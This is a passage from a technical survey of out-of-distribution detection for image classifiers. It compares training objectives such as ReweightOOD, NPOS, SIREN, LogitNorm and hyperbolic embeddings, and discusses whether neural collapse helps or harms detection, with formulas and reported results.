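
The number of prototypes in PID rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of 1.7 per class. If every class kept at least one, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended with exactly one. This is hard to reconcile with PALM's finding that more prototypes work better, unless the extra ones are useful mainly earlier in training. Training PALM with six prototypes per class and merging them for the last 200 epochs would test this explanation.

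## What other training objectives have been proposed?

CIDER, DHE and PALM pull images toward prototypes on the sphere and differ mainly in how they place those prototypes. Other methods give some pairs of images more weight, add outliers, learn how tightly each class should cluster, limit the length of the features, or replace the sphere with a space that suits class hierarchies.

### Weighting pairs of images

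The ID images farthest from their class centre largely determine a detector's threshold, but a loss that averages over all pairs of images can be low even when a few images are far away. *ReweightOOD* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) therefore aims to shrink the smallest sphere enclosing each class. Its loss gives more weight to same-class pairs that are still far apart and to different-class pairs that are still close together.

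Let $s^w_j$ be the cosines of the same-class pairs in a batch and $s^b_i$ those of the different-class pairs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\sum_i \exp(w^b_i s^b_i/\tau) - \log\sum_j \exp(w^w_j s^w_j/\tau),$$

$$w^b_i = \sigma(m_b s^b_i + c_b), \qquad w^w_j = \sigma(m_w s^w_j + c_w),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The weights have the intended effect if $m_b$ is positive and $m_w$ is negative. The following table uses illustrative values of $m_b = 10$, $c_b = -5$, $m_w = -10$, $c_w = 5$ and $\tau = 0.1$ for a batch with two pairs of each kind.

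| Pair | Cosine | Weight | Share of the pull or push without weights | Share with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, close | 0.9 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.3% |
| Same class, far | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2% | 99.7% |
| Different classes, close | 0.8 | 0.95 | 99.8% | 99.997% |
| Different classes, far | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.003% |

The weights matter mostly for same-class pairs. This loss sums the positives inside the logarithm, so without the weights it pulls almost entirely on the pair that is already close. SupCon averages outside the logarithm and already pulls harder on distant positives, so the weights partly solve a problem that SupCon doesn't have.

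The shares in the table assume that training treats the weights as fixed numbers. If the gradient also passed through the weights, these constants would make the loss push the same-class pairs apart, because the product of weight and cosine falls from 0.25 to 0.02 as the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

In *ReweightOOD*, Regmi and colleagues report an average FPR95 38% lower than SupCon's on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. In the supplement's averages over three runs, FPR95 fell from 57.8% for the baseline, apparently the same loss without weights, to 41.7%. Half of this improvement comes from the handwritten digits of MNIST, where FPR95 fell from 72.6% to 16.8%. On Places365 it rose from 71.6% to 79.6%, close to CIDER's result on that set.

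Without the linear step inside $\sigma$, the average FPR95 rose from 38.4% to 54.7% in a single run. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so $\sigma$ alone gives weights between 0.27 and 0.73, which are too similar to have much effect.

ReweightOOD also did well on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 10.0%, compared with 12.1% for KNN+ and 16.4% for CIDER. On ImageNet-100, AUROC rose only from 97.32% to 97.55%. The ImageNet-100 values for the baseline and SupCon are identical on six of seven OOD sets, which suggests a copying error.

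### Synthetic outliers at the edge of the data

All the losses so far act only on ID images, so they affect OOD embeddings indirectly. Training can act on the space outside the classes directly if it has examples of what might lie there. An earlier method, VOS, creates such examples by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and sampling from its edges. NPOS, or non-parametric outlier synthesis, which Tao and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops this assumption and finds the edges with nearest-neighbour distances:

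1. For each ID embedding, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training embeddings.
2. Select the embeddings with the largest distances, which lie where the training data are sparse.
3. Create candidate outliers by adding Gaussian noise to the selected embeddings.
4. Keep the candidates that are farthest from their own k-th nearest ID neighbour and discard the rest, since some will have landed back inside a class.
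5. Train a small binary classifier $g$ to distinguish ID embeddings from the outliers, alongside a loss that groups the ID images by class.

For an ID embedding $\mathbf{z}$ and an outlier $\mathbf{v}$, the binary loss is

$$-\log\sigma(g(\mathbf{z})) - \log\big(1-\sigma(g(\mathbf{v}))\big).$$

Its gradient reaches the encoder through $\mathbf{z}$, so training moves the ID embeddings to where the classifier can tell them from the outliers.

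The amount of noise determines how far outside the data the outliers lie. In 128 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 per dimension turns a unit vector by about 19 degrees, while a standard deviation of 0.1 turns it by about 48 degrees. CIDER's embeddings of CIFAR-10 images lie about 21 degrees from their class prototype on average, so the smaller amount of noise could leave many outliers inside a class that loose. The larger amount could put them so far away that they are too easy to recognise.

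The best evidence for choosing NPOS over contrastive losses is Li and Zhang's fine-tuning comparison, where NPOS had an FPR95 about two points lower than CIDER's.

### Real outliers and SupCon

Another option is to train on real images from outside the ID classes. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) adds these outliers to a contrastive loss, which pushes an outlier and an ID image apart until they are at least a fixed distance from each other. The loss leaves out pairs of two outliers, so it doesn't constrain the distance between them. Treating the outliers as one more class would pull them all together, even if one shows stripes and another a house number.

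Seifi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extend SupCon in the same way. For the projected embeddings $\mathbf{z}^O_i$ of $N_O$ outliers and $\mathbf{z}_j$ of the ID images, they add

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N_O}\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^{O\top}\mathbf{z}_j/\tau).$$

This term has the form of SupCon's denominator without a numerator, so it only pushes embeddings apart. The method also learns one prototype per class in the penultimate layer. A tightness term pulls each ID image's features in this layer toward its class prototype, and another term pushes the outliers' features away from all prototypes. Unlike CIDER's loss, this loss therefore shapes the penultimate features directly. The detector scores an image by the cosine similarity between its penultimate features and the nearest prototype.

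If no real outliers are available, Seifi and colleagues make some by mixing features of ID images. They take an image's features $\mathbf{f}_i$, find the most similar features $\mathbf{f}_j$ from another class, and compute

$$\mathbf{f}^O = \lambda\,\mathbf{f}_i + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{f}_j,$$

where $\lambda$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. Most of these points lie between two neighbouring classes, where a motorcyclist might lie between pedestrians and vehicles. But about 18% of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9. These "outliers" lie almost on top of an ID image, or beyond it.

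They first trained a ResNet-18 with SupCon for 500 epochs, then for 50 more with the added terms. Their real outliers were texture images from a dataset that they also used as one of ten OOD test sets. The table shows the FPR95 averaged over the other nine sets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 22.8% | 69.2% |
| SupCon with prototypes | 14.5% | 54.2% |
| With real outliers | 12.8% | 50.9% |
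| With mixed outliers | 13.1% | 51.0% |

Mixed outliers worked almost as well as real ones, which is encouraging because they take very little effort to produce. Adding either kind helped much less than switching from CE to SupCon with prototypes. Neither improved near-OOD detection of CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 network, where FPR95 was 83.5% without outliers, 84.7% with real ones and 84.1% with mixed ones.

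Seifi and colleagues also compared their method with others after a shorter run of 100 epochs. They state that, with real outliers, FPR95 was lower than the best earlier result by 22.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 on CIFAR-100, but these figures leave out the strongest competitors in their tables. On CIFAR-10, the strongest was LogitNorm, with an FPR95 of 25.9% compared with 19.5% for their method. On CIFAR-100, it was SSD+, at 62.2% compared with 61.9%.

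Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, creates synthetic outliers as images, whereas both kinds described above are feature vectors. Regmi also argues that most research has tested relatively easy cases.

### Learning the concentration of each class

CIDER's derivation assumes that all classes are equally tight. *SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption for object detection, where a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. An unfamiliar object can appear next to familiar ones, so the detector has to score each object separately.

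SIREN models every class by a vMF distribution with its own concentration $\kappa_c$, which training adjusts along with the network. For an object of class $y$ with unit-length embedding $\mathbf{r}$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{Z_d(\kappa_y)\exp(\kappa_y\,\boldsymbol\mu_y^\top\mathbf{r})}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa_j)\exp(\kappa_j\,\boldsymbol\mu_j^\top\mathbf{r})}.$$

The factors $Z_d$ no longer cancel, because they differ between classes. A tight class has a higher density near its prototype than a looser class, and a lower density farther away. In three dimensions, the density at an angle $\theta$ from the prototype is approximately $\frac{\kappa}{2\pi}e^{\kappa(\cos\theta-1)}$. If one class has a concentration of 20 and another has 5, an embedding 15 degrees from both prototypes belongs to the tight class with a probability of 71%. At 40 degrees from both, the probability is 11%.

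SIREN updates its prototypes with a moving average, as CIDER does, and adds its loss to the usual losses for classifying and locating objects. It has no dispersion loss, so only the denominator in its loss separates the classes.

Du and colleagues trained a detection network on PASCAL-VOC, photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object, and on street scenes from BDD100K. The table shows results with objects from MS-COCO, another photograph collection, as OOD inputs.

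| Training and score | FPR95, PASCAL-VOC | AUROC, PASCAL-VOC | FPR95, BDD100K | AUROC, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, KNN | 91.80% | 62.15% | 64.75% | 80.90% |
| SIREN, vMF density | 75.49% | 76.10% | 67.54% | 80.06% |
| SIREN, KNN | 64.77% | 78.23% | 53.97% | 86.56% |

Training with SIREN clearly improves detection with the KNN score. The vMF density is the natural score for this loss, but it does worse than KNN on both datasets. On BDD100K it does slightly worse than KNN on a network trained without SIREN. SIREN's embeddings, like CIDER's, therefore seem to fit the vMF model imperfectly.

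Learning the concentrations made only a small difference. On PASCAL-VOC, the AUROC with the KNN score was 78.23% with learned concentrations, 77.67% with every class's concentration fixed at 10, and 74.93% with it fixed at 1. Most of the benefit seems to come from pulling the objects toward prototypes. SIREN added no measurable training time to Faster R-CNN, an older detection network, which took 2.1 hours to train with or without it. Training with VOS took 4.3 hours.

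### Classifying by distance to learned centres

CASE, the method by Feng and colleagues that learns its class centres by gradient descent, replaces the classifier's last layer with distances to these centres. Let $e_j$ be the squared distance between an image's unit-length features and the unit-length centre of class $j$. The compactness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\log\frac{\exp(-e_y/s)}{\sum_j\exp(-e_j/s)},$$

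where the network computes a scale $s$ between 0 and 1 for each image from the image's own features.

This objective is very similar to CIDER, despite its different form. For unit vectors, $e_j = 2 - 2\cos\theta_j$, and the constant 2 cancels between the numerator and the denominator, leaving a softmax over cosines with temperature $s/2$. An image with $s = 0.2$ therefore has the same loss as it would under CIDER with $\tau = 0.1$ and the same prototypes.

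A separability loss then moves the centres apart. The printed formula averages $\exp(\|\mathbf{w}_j-\mathbf{w}_k\|^2)$ over pairs of centres, and minimising that would pull them together. Feng and colleagues say the loss maximises these distances, so the exponent is presumably missing a minus sign.

One study compared several training losses on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 and nine OOD sets, using ODIN as the detection score for every loss. ODIN is a variant of MSP that adjusts the softmax temperature and slightly alters the input image. An earlier method by the same researchers, CESED, uses a similar compactness loss but fixes evenly spaced centres in advance.

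| Training | Class centres | Separability loss | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | – | – | 77.18% |
| CESED | Fixed and evenly spaced | No | 52.47% |
| CASE | Learned | No | 52.58% |
| CASE | Learned | Yes | 47.34% |

The separability loss lowered the FPR95 by 5.2 points. CASE's result varied by only 0.9 points over five runs, so this drop is firmer evidence for a separation term than CIDER's ablation. But wide separation between the centres may not explain the improvement, because CESED, whose centres are evenly spaced, did no better than CASE without the separability loss.

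Feng and colleagues attribute CASE's lead over CESED to its learned centres. The table doesn't support this either, since learned centres alone made no difference. They may help in combination with the loss, for example if the loss moves similar classes apart while still letting the centres adapt to the images.

G-ODIN outperformed CASE on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 17.10% compared with 20.18%. G-ODIN trains a classifier and divides its logits by a learned scale.

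### Limiting length during training

Cross-entropy (CE) training rewards long logit vectors, since scaling up the logits of a correctly classified image lowers its loss. Wei and colleagues (2022) observed in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that the logits keep growing during training for this reason. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector $\mathbf{f}$ by its length before computing the loss:

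$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(f_y/(\tau\|\mathbf{f}\|)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(f_j/(\tau\|\mathbf{f}\|)\big)}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 now give the same loss as logits of 4, 2 and 0. At the recommended temperature of 0.04, both become 22.4, 11.2 and 0. The network can lower the loss only by changing the proportions between the logits, so scaling them all up has no effect.

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024), in *T2FNorm*, argue that LogitNorm leaves a shortcut. The network can keep its logits short by making the weights of the last layer small and uniform, which lets irrelevant features influence the result. They therefore normalise the penultimate features instead and leave the last layer free. If $\phi(\mathbf{x})$ are the features, the last layer receives

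$$\mathbf{h} = \frac{\phi(\mathbf{x})}{\tau\,\|\phi(\mathbf{x})\|},$$

which has length 10 at their temperature of 0.1. T2FNorm still uses normalised features to choose a class at test time, but the detector receives $\phi(\mathbf{x})/\tau$, with its original length.

T2FNorm removes the incentive for long features during training but keeps feature length for scoring, whereas distance-based detection usually removes length before scoring. Features come from ReLU units that respond to patterns in the training classes. CE training strengthens all these responses, so an OOD image that contains a few of the patterns can also produce long features. Without that incentive, length becomes more useful for separating ID from OOD images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 trained with T2FNorm, the average feature length was between 0.9 and 1 for ID images and 0.15 for OOD images.

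Such a difference in feature length has a large effect on the softmax. Suppose there are ten classes, each with a weight vector of length 1, and two images whose features have a cosine of 0.8 with the same weight vector and 0.2 with the other nine. If the features are multiplied by 10 before the softmax, an image with features of length 1 has an MSP of 0.98, while one with features of length 0.15 has an MSP of 0.21. If the detector normalised the features to length 1 before scaling them, both images would score 0.98.

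Regmi and colleagues interpret the average ID feature length near 1 as a sign that ID features lie close to a sphere even before normalisation. However, the loss doesn't depend on feature length, so it can't push lengths towards 1. The value may come from weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights throughout training. The features of individual images could also differ considerably in length and still average near 1.

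With MSP on CIFAR-10, the mean FPR95 was 53.4% for CE, 22.1% for LogitNorm and 19.7% for T2FNorm, using the same ResNet-18. These are large improvements for methods that add a single division, but they depend on the detection score used. With ODIN, Feng and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 50.75% for LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, hardly better than the 52.53% for CE. On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm was worse than CE, at 81.83% compared with 77.18%.

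LogitNorm also comes close to some contrastive methods on CIFAR-10. *ReweightOOD* reports an FPR95 of 17.2% for LogitNorm and 16.4% for CIDER, although KNN+ reached 12.1%. On CIFAR-100, Seifi and colleagues found a much larger gap, with 76.7% for LogitNorm and 62.2% for SSD+. Contrastive training may therefore be worth the extra effort mainly when there are many classes.

### Hyperbolic space for class hierarchies

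Classes often form a tree, with roses and tulips under flowers, buses and trains under vehicles, and both groups under a common root. If the tree is laid out in flat space with its root at the center, the lower levels become crowded, because the number of nodes can multiply at every level while the circumference of a circle grows only in proportion to its radius.

Hyperbolic space has much more room far from the centre. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of 31 on a flat plane and 466 on a hyperbolic plane. A common way to represent this space is the Poincaré ball, which fits it inside an ordinary ball of radius 1 by stretching distances near the edge:

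$$d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \cosh^{-1}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|^2}{(1-\|\mathbf{x}\|^2)(1-\|\mathbf{y}\|^2)}\right).$$

Suppose two points lie in perpendicular directions from the centre, each at a Euclidean distance of 0.9. The hyperbolic distance between them is 5.2, and the route through the centre is only slightly longer, at 5.9. Distances in a tree are similar, since the path between two branches passes through their common ancestor.

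Kasarla and colleagues used this space in 2025 to build what they call balanced hyperbolic embeddings. They start from a known hierarchy, such as the superclasses that come with CIFAR-100, and give every node a point in a 64-dimensional ball. They then adjust the points with two losses:

- The distortion loss is the relative difference between the hyperbolic distance of two nodes and the number of steps between them in the tree. Roses and tulips are two steps apart, while roses and buses are four.
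- The norm loss keeps all nodes at the same level equally far from the centre. Without it, classes in small branches can end up closer to the centre than others.

The class points then stay fixed. The network maps each image into the ball, and a cross-entropy loss uses the negative distances to the class points as logits. An image near the centre of the ball is about equally far from every class point, so the softmax gives each class a similar probability. Kasarla and colleagues found that most OOD images landed nearer the centre than ID images.

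CIDER and DHE aim to place every pair of classes equally far apart, whereas here related classes deliberately stay closer together than unrelated ones.

Kasarla and colleagues tested 13 existing scores on 13 datasets, mostly comparing hyperbolic training with an ordinary classifier on the same network. On CIFAR-100, hyperbolic training lowered FPR95 for all 13 scores, for example from 58.24% to 49.46% for MSP and from 47.95% to 44.00% for KNN. It raised near-OOD AUROC for eight scores and lowered it for five. On ImageNet-100, most scores also improved, but the FPR95 of KNN rose from 37.13% to 45.74%.

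The comparison with contrastive methods is much narrower, covering only the KNN score on CIFAR-100 with the released CIDER and PALM models. Hyperbolic training had an FPR95 of 35.83%, compared with 38.27% for PALM and 43.24% for CIDER. On the near-OOD sets, its AUROC of 78.50% was slightly below PALM's and almost the same as an ordinary classifier's. Hyperbolic training also used information about the class hierarchy that CIDER and PALM did not have.

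Hyperbolic training lowered the FPR95 for four of five scores even when the class points ignored the hierarchy, so the hierarchy is not the only source of the gains. Balancing the tree mattered less for detection than for classification. Poincaré Embeddings, an older way of placing the classes, gave a slightly higher AUROC with MSP (83.48% compared with 82.43%) but much lower classification accuracy (61.2% compared with 73.4%).

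The results were also very sensitive to curvature, which sets how quickly distances stretch toward the edge. The FPR95 with MSP was 49.46% at the chosen curvature of 1, but 74.99% at 0.75 and 82.31% at 1.5, both much worse than an ordinary classifier's. Classification accuracy was also highest at a curvature of 1, but it varied much less, from 68.9% to 73.2% across the five curvatures tested.

### Requirements and fair comparisons

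None of these papers compares all eight methods, and their averages cover different OOD sets. The last column of the table lists comparisons that use the same network type and the same ID data. Training lengths can still differ, as they do for the released CIDER and PALM models.

| Method | Labels | Outliers | Extra training cost | Compared on the same network and ID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReweightOOD | Classes | None | A weight for each pair | KNN+, CIDER and LogitNorm on CIFAR-10; SupCon on CIFAR-100 |
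| NPOS | Classes | Synthetic | Repeated nearest-neighbour searches | SSD+, CIDER and PALM on CIFAR-10, by Li and Zhang |
| OOD-aware SupCon | Classes | Real or synthetic | 50 epochs after 500 of SupCon | CE on both CIFAR sets; SSD+ and LogitNorm in the 100-epoch tests |
| SIREN | Classes and object boxes | None | None measurable | KNN, Mahalanobis and VOS on PASCAL-VOC |
| CASE | Classes | None | A small extra layer | CE, CESED, G-ODIN and LogitNorm on both CIFAR sets |
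| LogitNorm | Classes | None | One division per image | CE and T2FNorm on both CIFAR sets |
| T2FNorm | Classes | None | One division per image | CE and LogitNorm on both CIFAR sets |
| Balanced hyperbolic embeddings | Classes and their hierarchy | None | Placing the class points beforehand | CE on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100; CIDER and PALM on CIFAR-100 |

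## Can class clusters become too tight?

CIDER, DHE and most of the other losses reward compact classes. Some researchers argue that classes can become too compact, because a network that shrinks each class to a point may also discard the features that would distinguish an unfamiliar input. Others report that this shrinkage improves detection. Both sides refer to neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, but they often mean different parts of it.

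### What neural collapse consists of

Neural collapse appears when training continues after a classifier already gets every training image right. It has four parts:

- NC1: the features of each class shrink to the class mean.
- NC2: the class means, measured from their common centre, form a simplex arrangement with equal lengths.
- NC3: the classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
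- NC4: the classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

The first two describe where the features lie, so they matter most to a distance-based detector. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, give the usual measure of NC1 as

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means themselves. The pseudoinverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ acts as an inverse along directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. A value of zero means full collapse. For NC2, researchers check how much the lengths of the centred class means vary and how far the cosines between them are from $-1/(C-1)$.

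NC1 doesn't measure variation outside the directions that separate the class means. Suppose the means of two classes differ only along the first axis, where the variance between classes is 1 and the variance within them is 0.01. NC1 is then 0.005, which indicates almost complete collapse, even if each class has a variance of 4 along the second axis.

The means of $C$ classes differ in at most $C-1$ directions, which span the class subspace. A ResNet-18 trained on ten classes has 512 features, so at least 503 directions lie outside this subspace. The effective rank shows how many directions a network really uses. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, it is

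$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

which equals $m$ when the variance is spread evenly over $m$ directions. A network with an NC1 near zero can have an effective rank of nine or of several hundred.

### How a class could hide an unfamiliar input

A feature that is the same in every training image can't help separate the training classes, so the loss doesn't train the network to preserve it. Weight decay then weakens the network's response to it. If an unfamiliar input differs from the training images only in this feature, its embedding falls in a training class's cluster.

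Suppose a network learns to tell two diseases apart on grey X-rays. It represents each image by two numbers, $a$ and $wb$, where $a$ is 1 for the first disease and −1 for the second, $b$ measures colour and $w$ is a weight. Every X-ray has $b = 0$, so the loss does not depend on $w$, and weight decay shrinks $w$. A colour photograph with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$ is 5 away from the first class when $w = 1$, but only 0.05 away when $w = 0.01$. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same effect for a linear model with a weight penalty, which can reach its optimum while ignoring every direction except the one that separates the classes.

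The detector can reject the photograph at a distance of 0.05 only if the class is tight enough. If X-rays of the first disease typically lie 0.2 from their class centre, the detector has to accept the photograph. If they all lie within 0.01, it can reject the photograph. Tighter classes therefore make detection easier in this example, and the loss of the colour feature is what makes it harder. The objection to compactness holds only if tightening the classes also makes the network lose such features.

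### Experiments that changed the tightness

*Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) reports that dividing the penultimate-layer features by their length made neural collapse occur earlier and improved detection. Normalisation also removes differences in length, so this result does not isolate the effect of tightness. Yang and colleagues seem to misread the study when they cite it as evidence that collapse is harmful.

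Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, changed collapse more directly. They trained networks on ImageNet-100 with a projector between the encoder and the classifier. The projector has two layers, whose weights are fixed in simplex arrangements throughout training, followed by normalisation. The detector uses the energy score, which depends on the logits rather than distances.

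In VGG17, an older image network, NC1 was 0.39 in the projector and 2.18 in the encoder. The projector was better at detection, with an average FPR95 of 65.1% over eight OOD sets, compared with 87.6% for the encoder. The encoder was better for learning new classes. When Harun and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the classes of the OOD sets, its error rate was 41.9% on the encoder's features and 66.4% on the projector's. In this study, collapse therefore improved detection but harmed transfer.

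NC1 does not explain all of the improvement, as the VGG17 results with different projectors show.

| Projector | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed layers, normalised | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Two trainable layers | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Two fixed layers, not normalised | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| One fixed layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Wider fixed layers | 0.320 | 69.7% |

The projector with one fixed layer collapsed slightly more than the standard one but was much worse at detection. In a small vision transformer, the full method lowered FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the features became less collapsed (NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75). The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 had FPR95 values of 94.9% and 97.4%, no better than the 95% expected from random guessing, so the method's large advantage over them is partly due to how weak they are.

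*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that tighter clusters can worsen OOD detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between an image's features and its class centre. With CenterLoss, the ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 2.5 to 7.5, but the average AUROC over three OOD sets fell from 94.83% to 93.66%.

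This is weak evidence, because the comparison used one training run of each version. Over five runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If runs without CenterLoss vary as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about the size of the reported effect. The score also doesn't measure distance alone, because a small network computes it from the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the class probabilities. Ray trained this network on noise and on house numbers from SVHN, one of the three test sources.

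Ray suggests that CenterLoss leaves less room between the classes, but this is hard to reconcile with the higher distance ratio. The other suggestion, that very tight classes make the covariance difficult to invert, is more plausible. This would affect the Mahalanobis score but not a cosine score.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that the effect of compactness can depend on what else the training does. They start from Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give outlier images equal probabilities for all classes. To this they add two losses on the normalised penultimate features $\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{w}_c$ is the normalised weight vector of class $c$:

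$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = -\mathbf{z}_{\text{ID}}^\top\mathbf{w}_y, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\big|\mathbf{z}_{\text{out}}^\top\mathbf{w}_c\big|.$$

The cluster loss pulls ID images toward the weight vector of their class. The separation loss makes outliers perpendicular to all the weight vectors, which moves them out of the subspace those vectors span. The network has 128 penultimate features, and the 100 weight vectors for CIFAR-100 span at most 100 dimensions, so at least 28 remain for the outliers.

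| Losses added to Outlier Exposure | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.36% | 37.77% |
| Cluster | 3.62% | 39.91% |
| Separation | 2.65% | 33.30% |
| Both | 2.49% | 29.47% |

On CIFAR-100, the cluster loss raised FPR95 by 2.1 points when used alone but lowered it by 3.8 points when combined with the separation loss. Tighter classes helped once training also pushed outliers away from them. The differences on CIFAR-10 are too small to add much evidence. The method also needs real outliers, which CIDER and PALM do not use.

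### Networks trained on one kind of image

A network should lose the most features when all its training images are of one kind, because many of the features that identify that kind don't help separate the classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, studied 11 such datasets, including tissue slides, satellite photographs and food. They held out about a third of the classes as in-domain OOD inputs and used other datasets, such as MNIST and SVHN, as out-of-domain inputs.

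Both this study and the 2026 one follow OpenOOD's convention for FPR95, which is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The table shows averages over ten of the 11 datasets, excluding the rock photographs, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier.

| Network and score | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 before fine-tuning, KNN | 79.7% | 0.9% |
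| DINOv2 after CE fine-tuning, KNN | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50 with CE, KNN | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 with CE, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 with SupCon, KNN | 61.5% | 32.9% |
| ResNet-50 with CE, DINOv2 filter before KNN | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that training discards useful features, because both use the same network and score. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the training classes made it better at detecting new classes of the same kind but much worse at detecting entirely different images.

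SupCon did worse than CE on out-of-domain inputs, but the SupCon network started from random weights, while the CE network started from weights trained on ImageNet. The gap could therefore come from the loss, perhaps because SupCon makes classes tighter, or from the difference in pretraining.

Yang and colleagues explain the failure with a theorem about representations that keep only the information needed to predict the label. Such a representation contains no information about features that are independent of the class, including those that identify the domain. Real networks may not discard this much information, and the experiments do not directly measure how much remains. The theorem also concerns only the training distribution, so it does not show how a network responds to a colour or texture absent from the training data.

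The features also retained more information than the classifier's outputs reflect. With colon tissue slides as the ID data, the out-of-domain figure was 53.0% for MSP but 13.2% for KNN. The 53.0% is the average over all the out-of-domain sets, although the abstract gives it as the result on MNIST, which was 38.2%.

The filter in the last row compares an image with the training images in DINOv2's original feature space. It rejects the image if its KNN distance is larger than that of 99% of the training images, and otherwise passes it to the ordinary detector. This almost solves the out-of-domain problem, but it relies on a second network rather than fixing the first one's features.

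*Beyond the Class Subspace* examines the geometry behind the failure. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 penultimate features, on each of eight single-domain datasets. On six of them, the effective rank of the features was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. They prove that ID and OOD inputs must have similar KNN scores if both groups vary little outside the class subspace and have similar positions inside it.

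Scores of similar size can still be easy to separate. If every ID distance were 0.001 and every OOD distance 0.002, the AUROC would be 100% despite the tiny difference. OOD features extended farther outside the class subspace than ID features in 38 of 40 tests. This probably explains why the Mahalanobis score, which gives more weight to directions with little ID variance, had an out-of-domain figure of 25.6%, compared with 35.0% for KNN.

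A low effective rank also does not predict which datasets fail. The network trained on rock photographs kept an effective rank about 62 times its number of classes, while the one trained on colon tissue collapsed severely. Yet in the 2025 study, the out-of-domain figure with KNN was 61.8% for rocks and 13.2% for colon tissue. This may be partly because the rock dataset has only about 1,550 training images, and partly because its classes are varied, since a detector must accept a larger region when classes are loose.

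### Restoring the lost dimensions

Yang and colleagues propose teacher-guided training to bring back the missing directions. A frozen DINOv2 network, the teacher, computes features for every training image. The method removes the directions in which the teacher's class means differ, which leaves a residual $\mathbf{u}$ that mostly describes style and other variation within classes. The network being trained, the student, has a small extra head $h$ that predicts this residual from its own features $\mathbf{z}$:

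$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos(h(\mathbf{z}),\mathbf{u})\big].$$

After training, the detector needs neither the teacher nor the extra head. The table shows averages over the eight datasets for a ResNet-50.

| Score | Out-of-domain, CE | Out-of-domain, teacher-guided | In-domain, CE | In-domain, teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
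| KNN | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 tests, for example from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite images. The results support the idea that variation outside the class subspace is useful, but the student also benefits from the teacher's much larger training set, so raising the rank with less informative features might not help. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, the out-of-domain figure with the Mahalanobis score fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

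### Detectors that make use of collapse

*NECO* is also the name of a detector, which relies on an additional property. Ben Ammar and colleagues found that the mean of the OOD features became more nearly perpendicular to the ID class means as training progressed. Their score therefore measures how much of a feature vector $\mathbf{h}$ lies in the subspace of the ID data:

$$S_{\text{NECO}}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\|P\mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{h}\|},$$

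where $P$ projects onto the first principal directions of the ID features. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vector and this subspace. For vision transformers, they multiply it by the largest logit.

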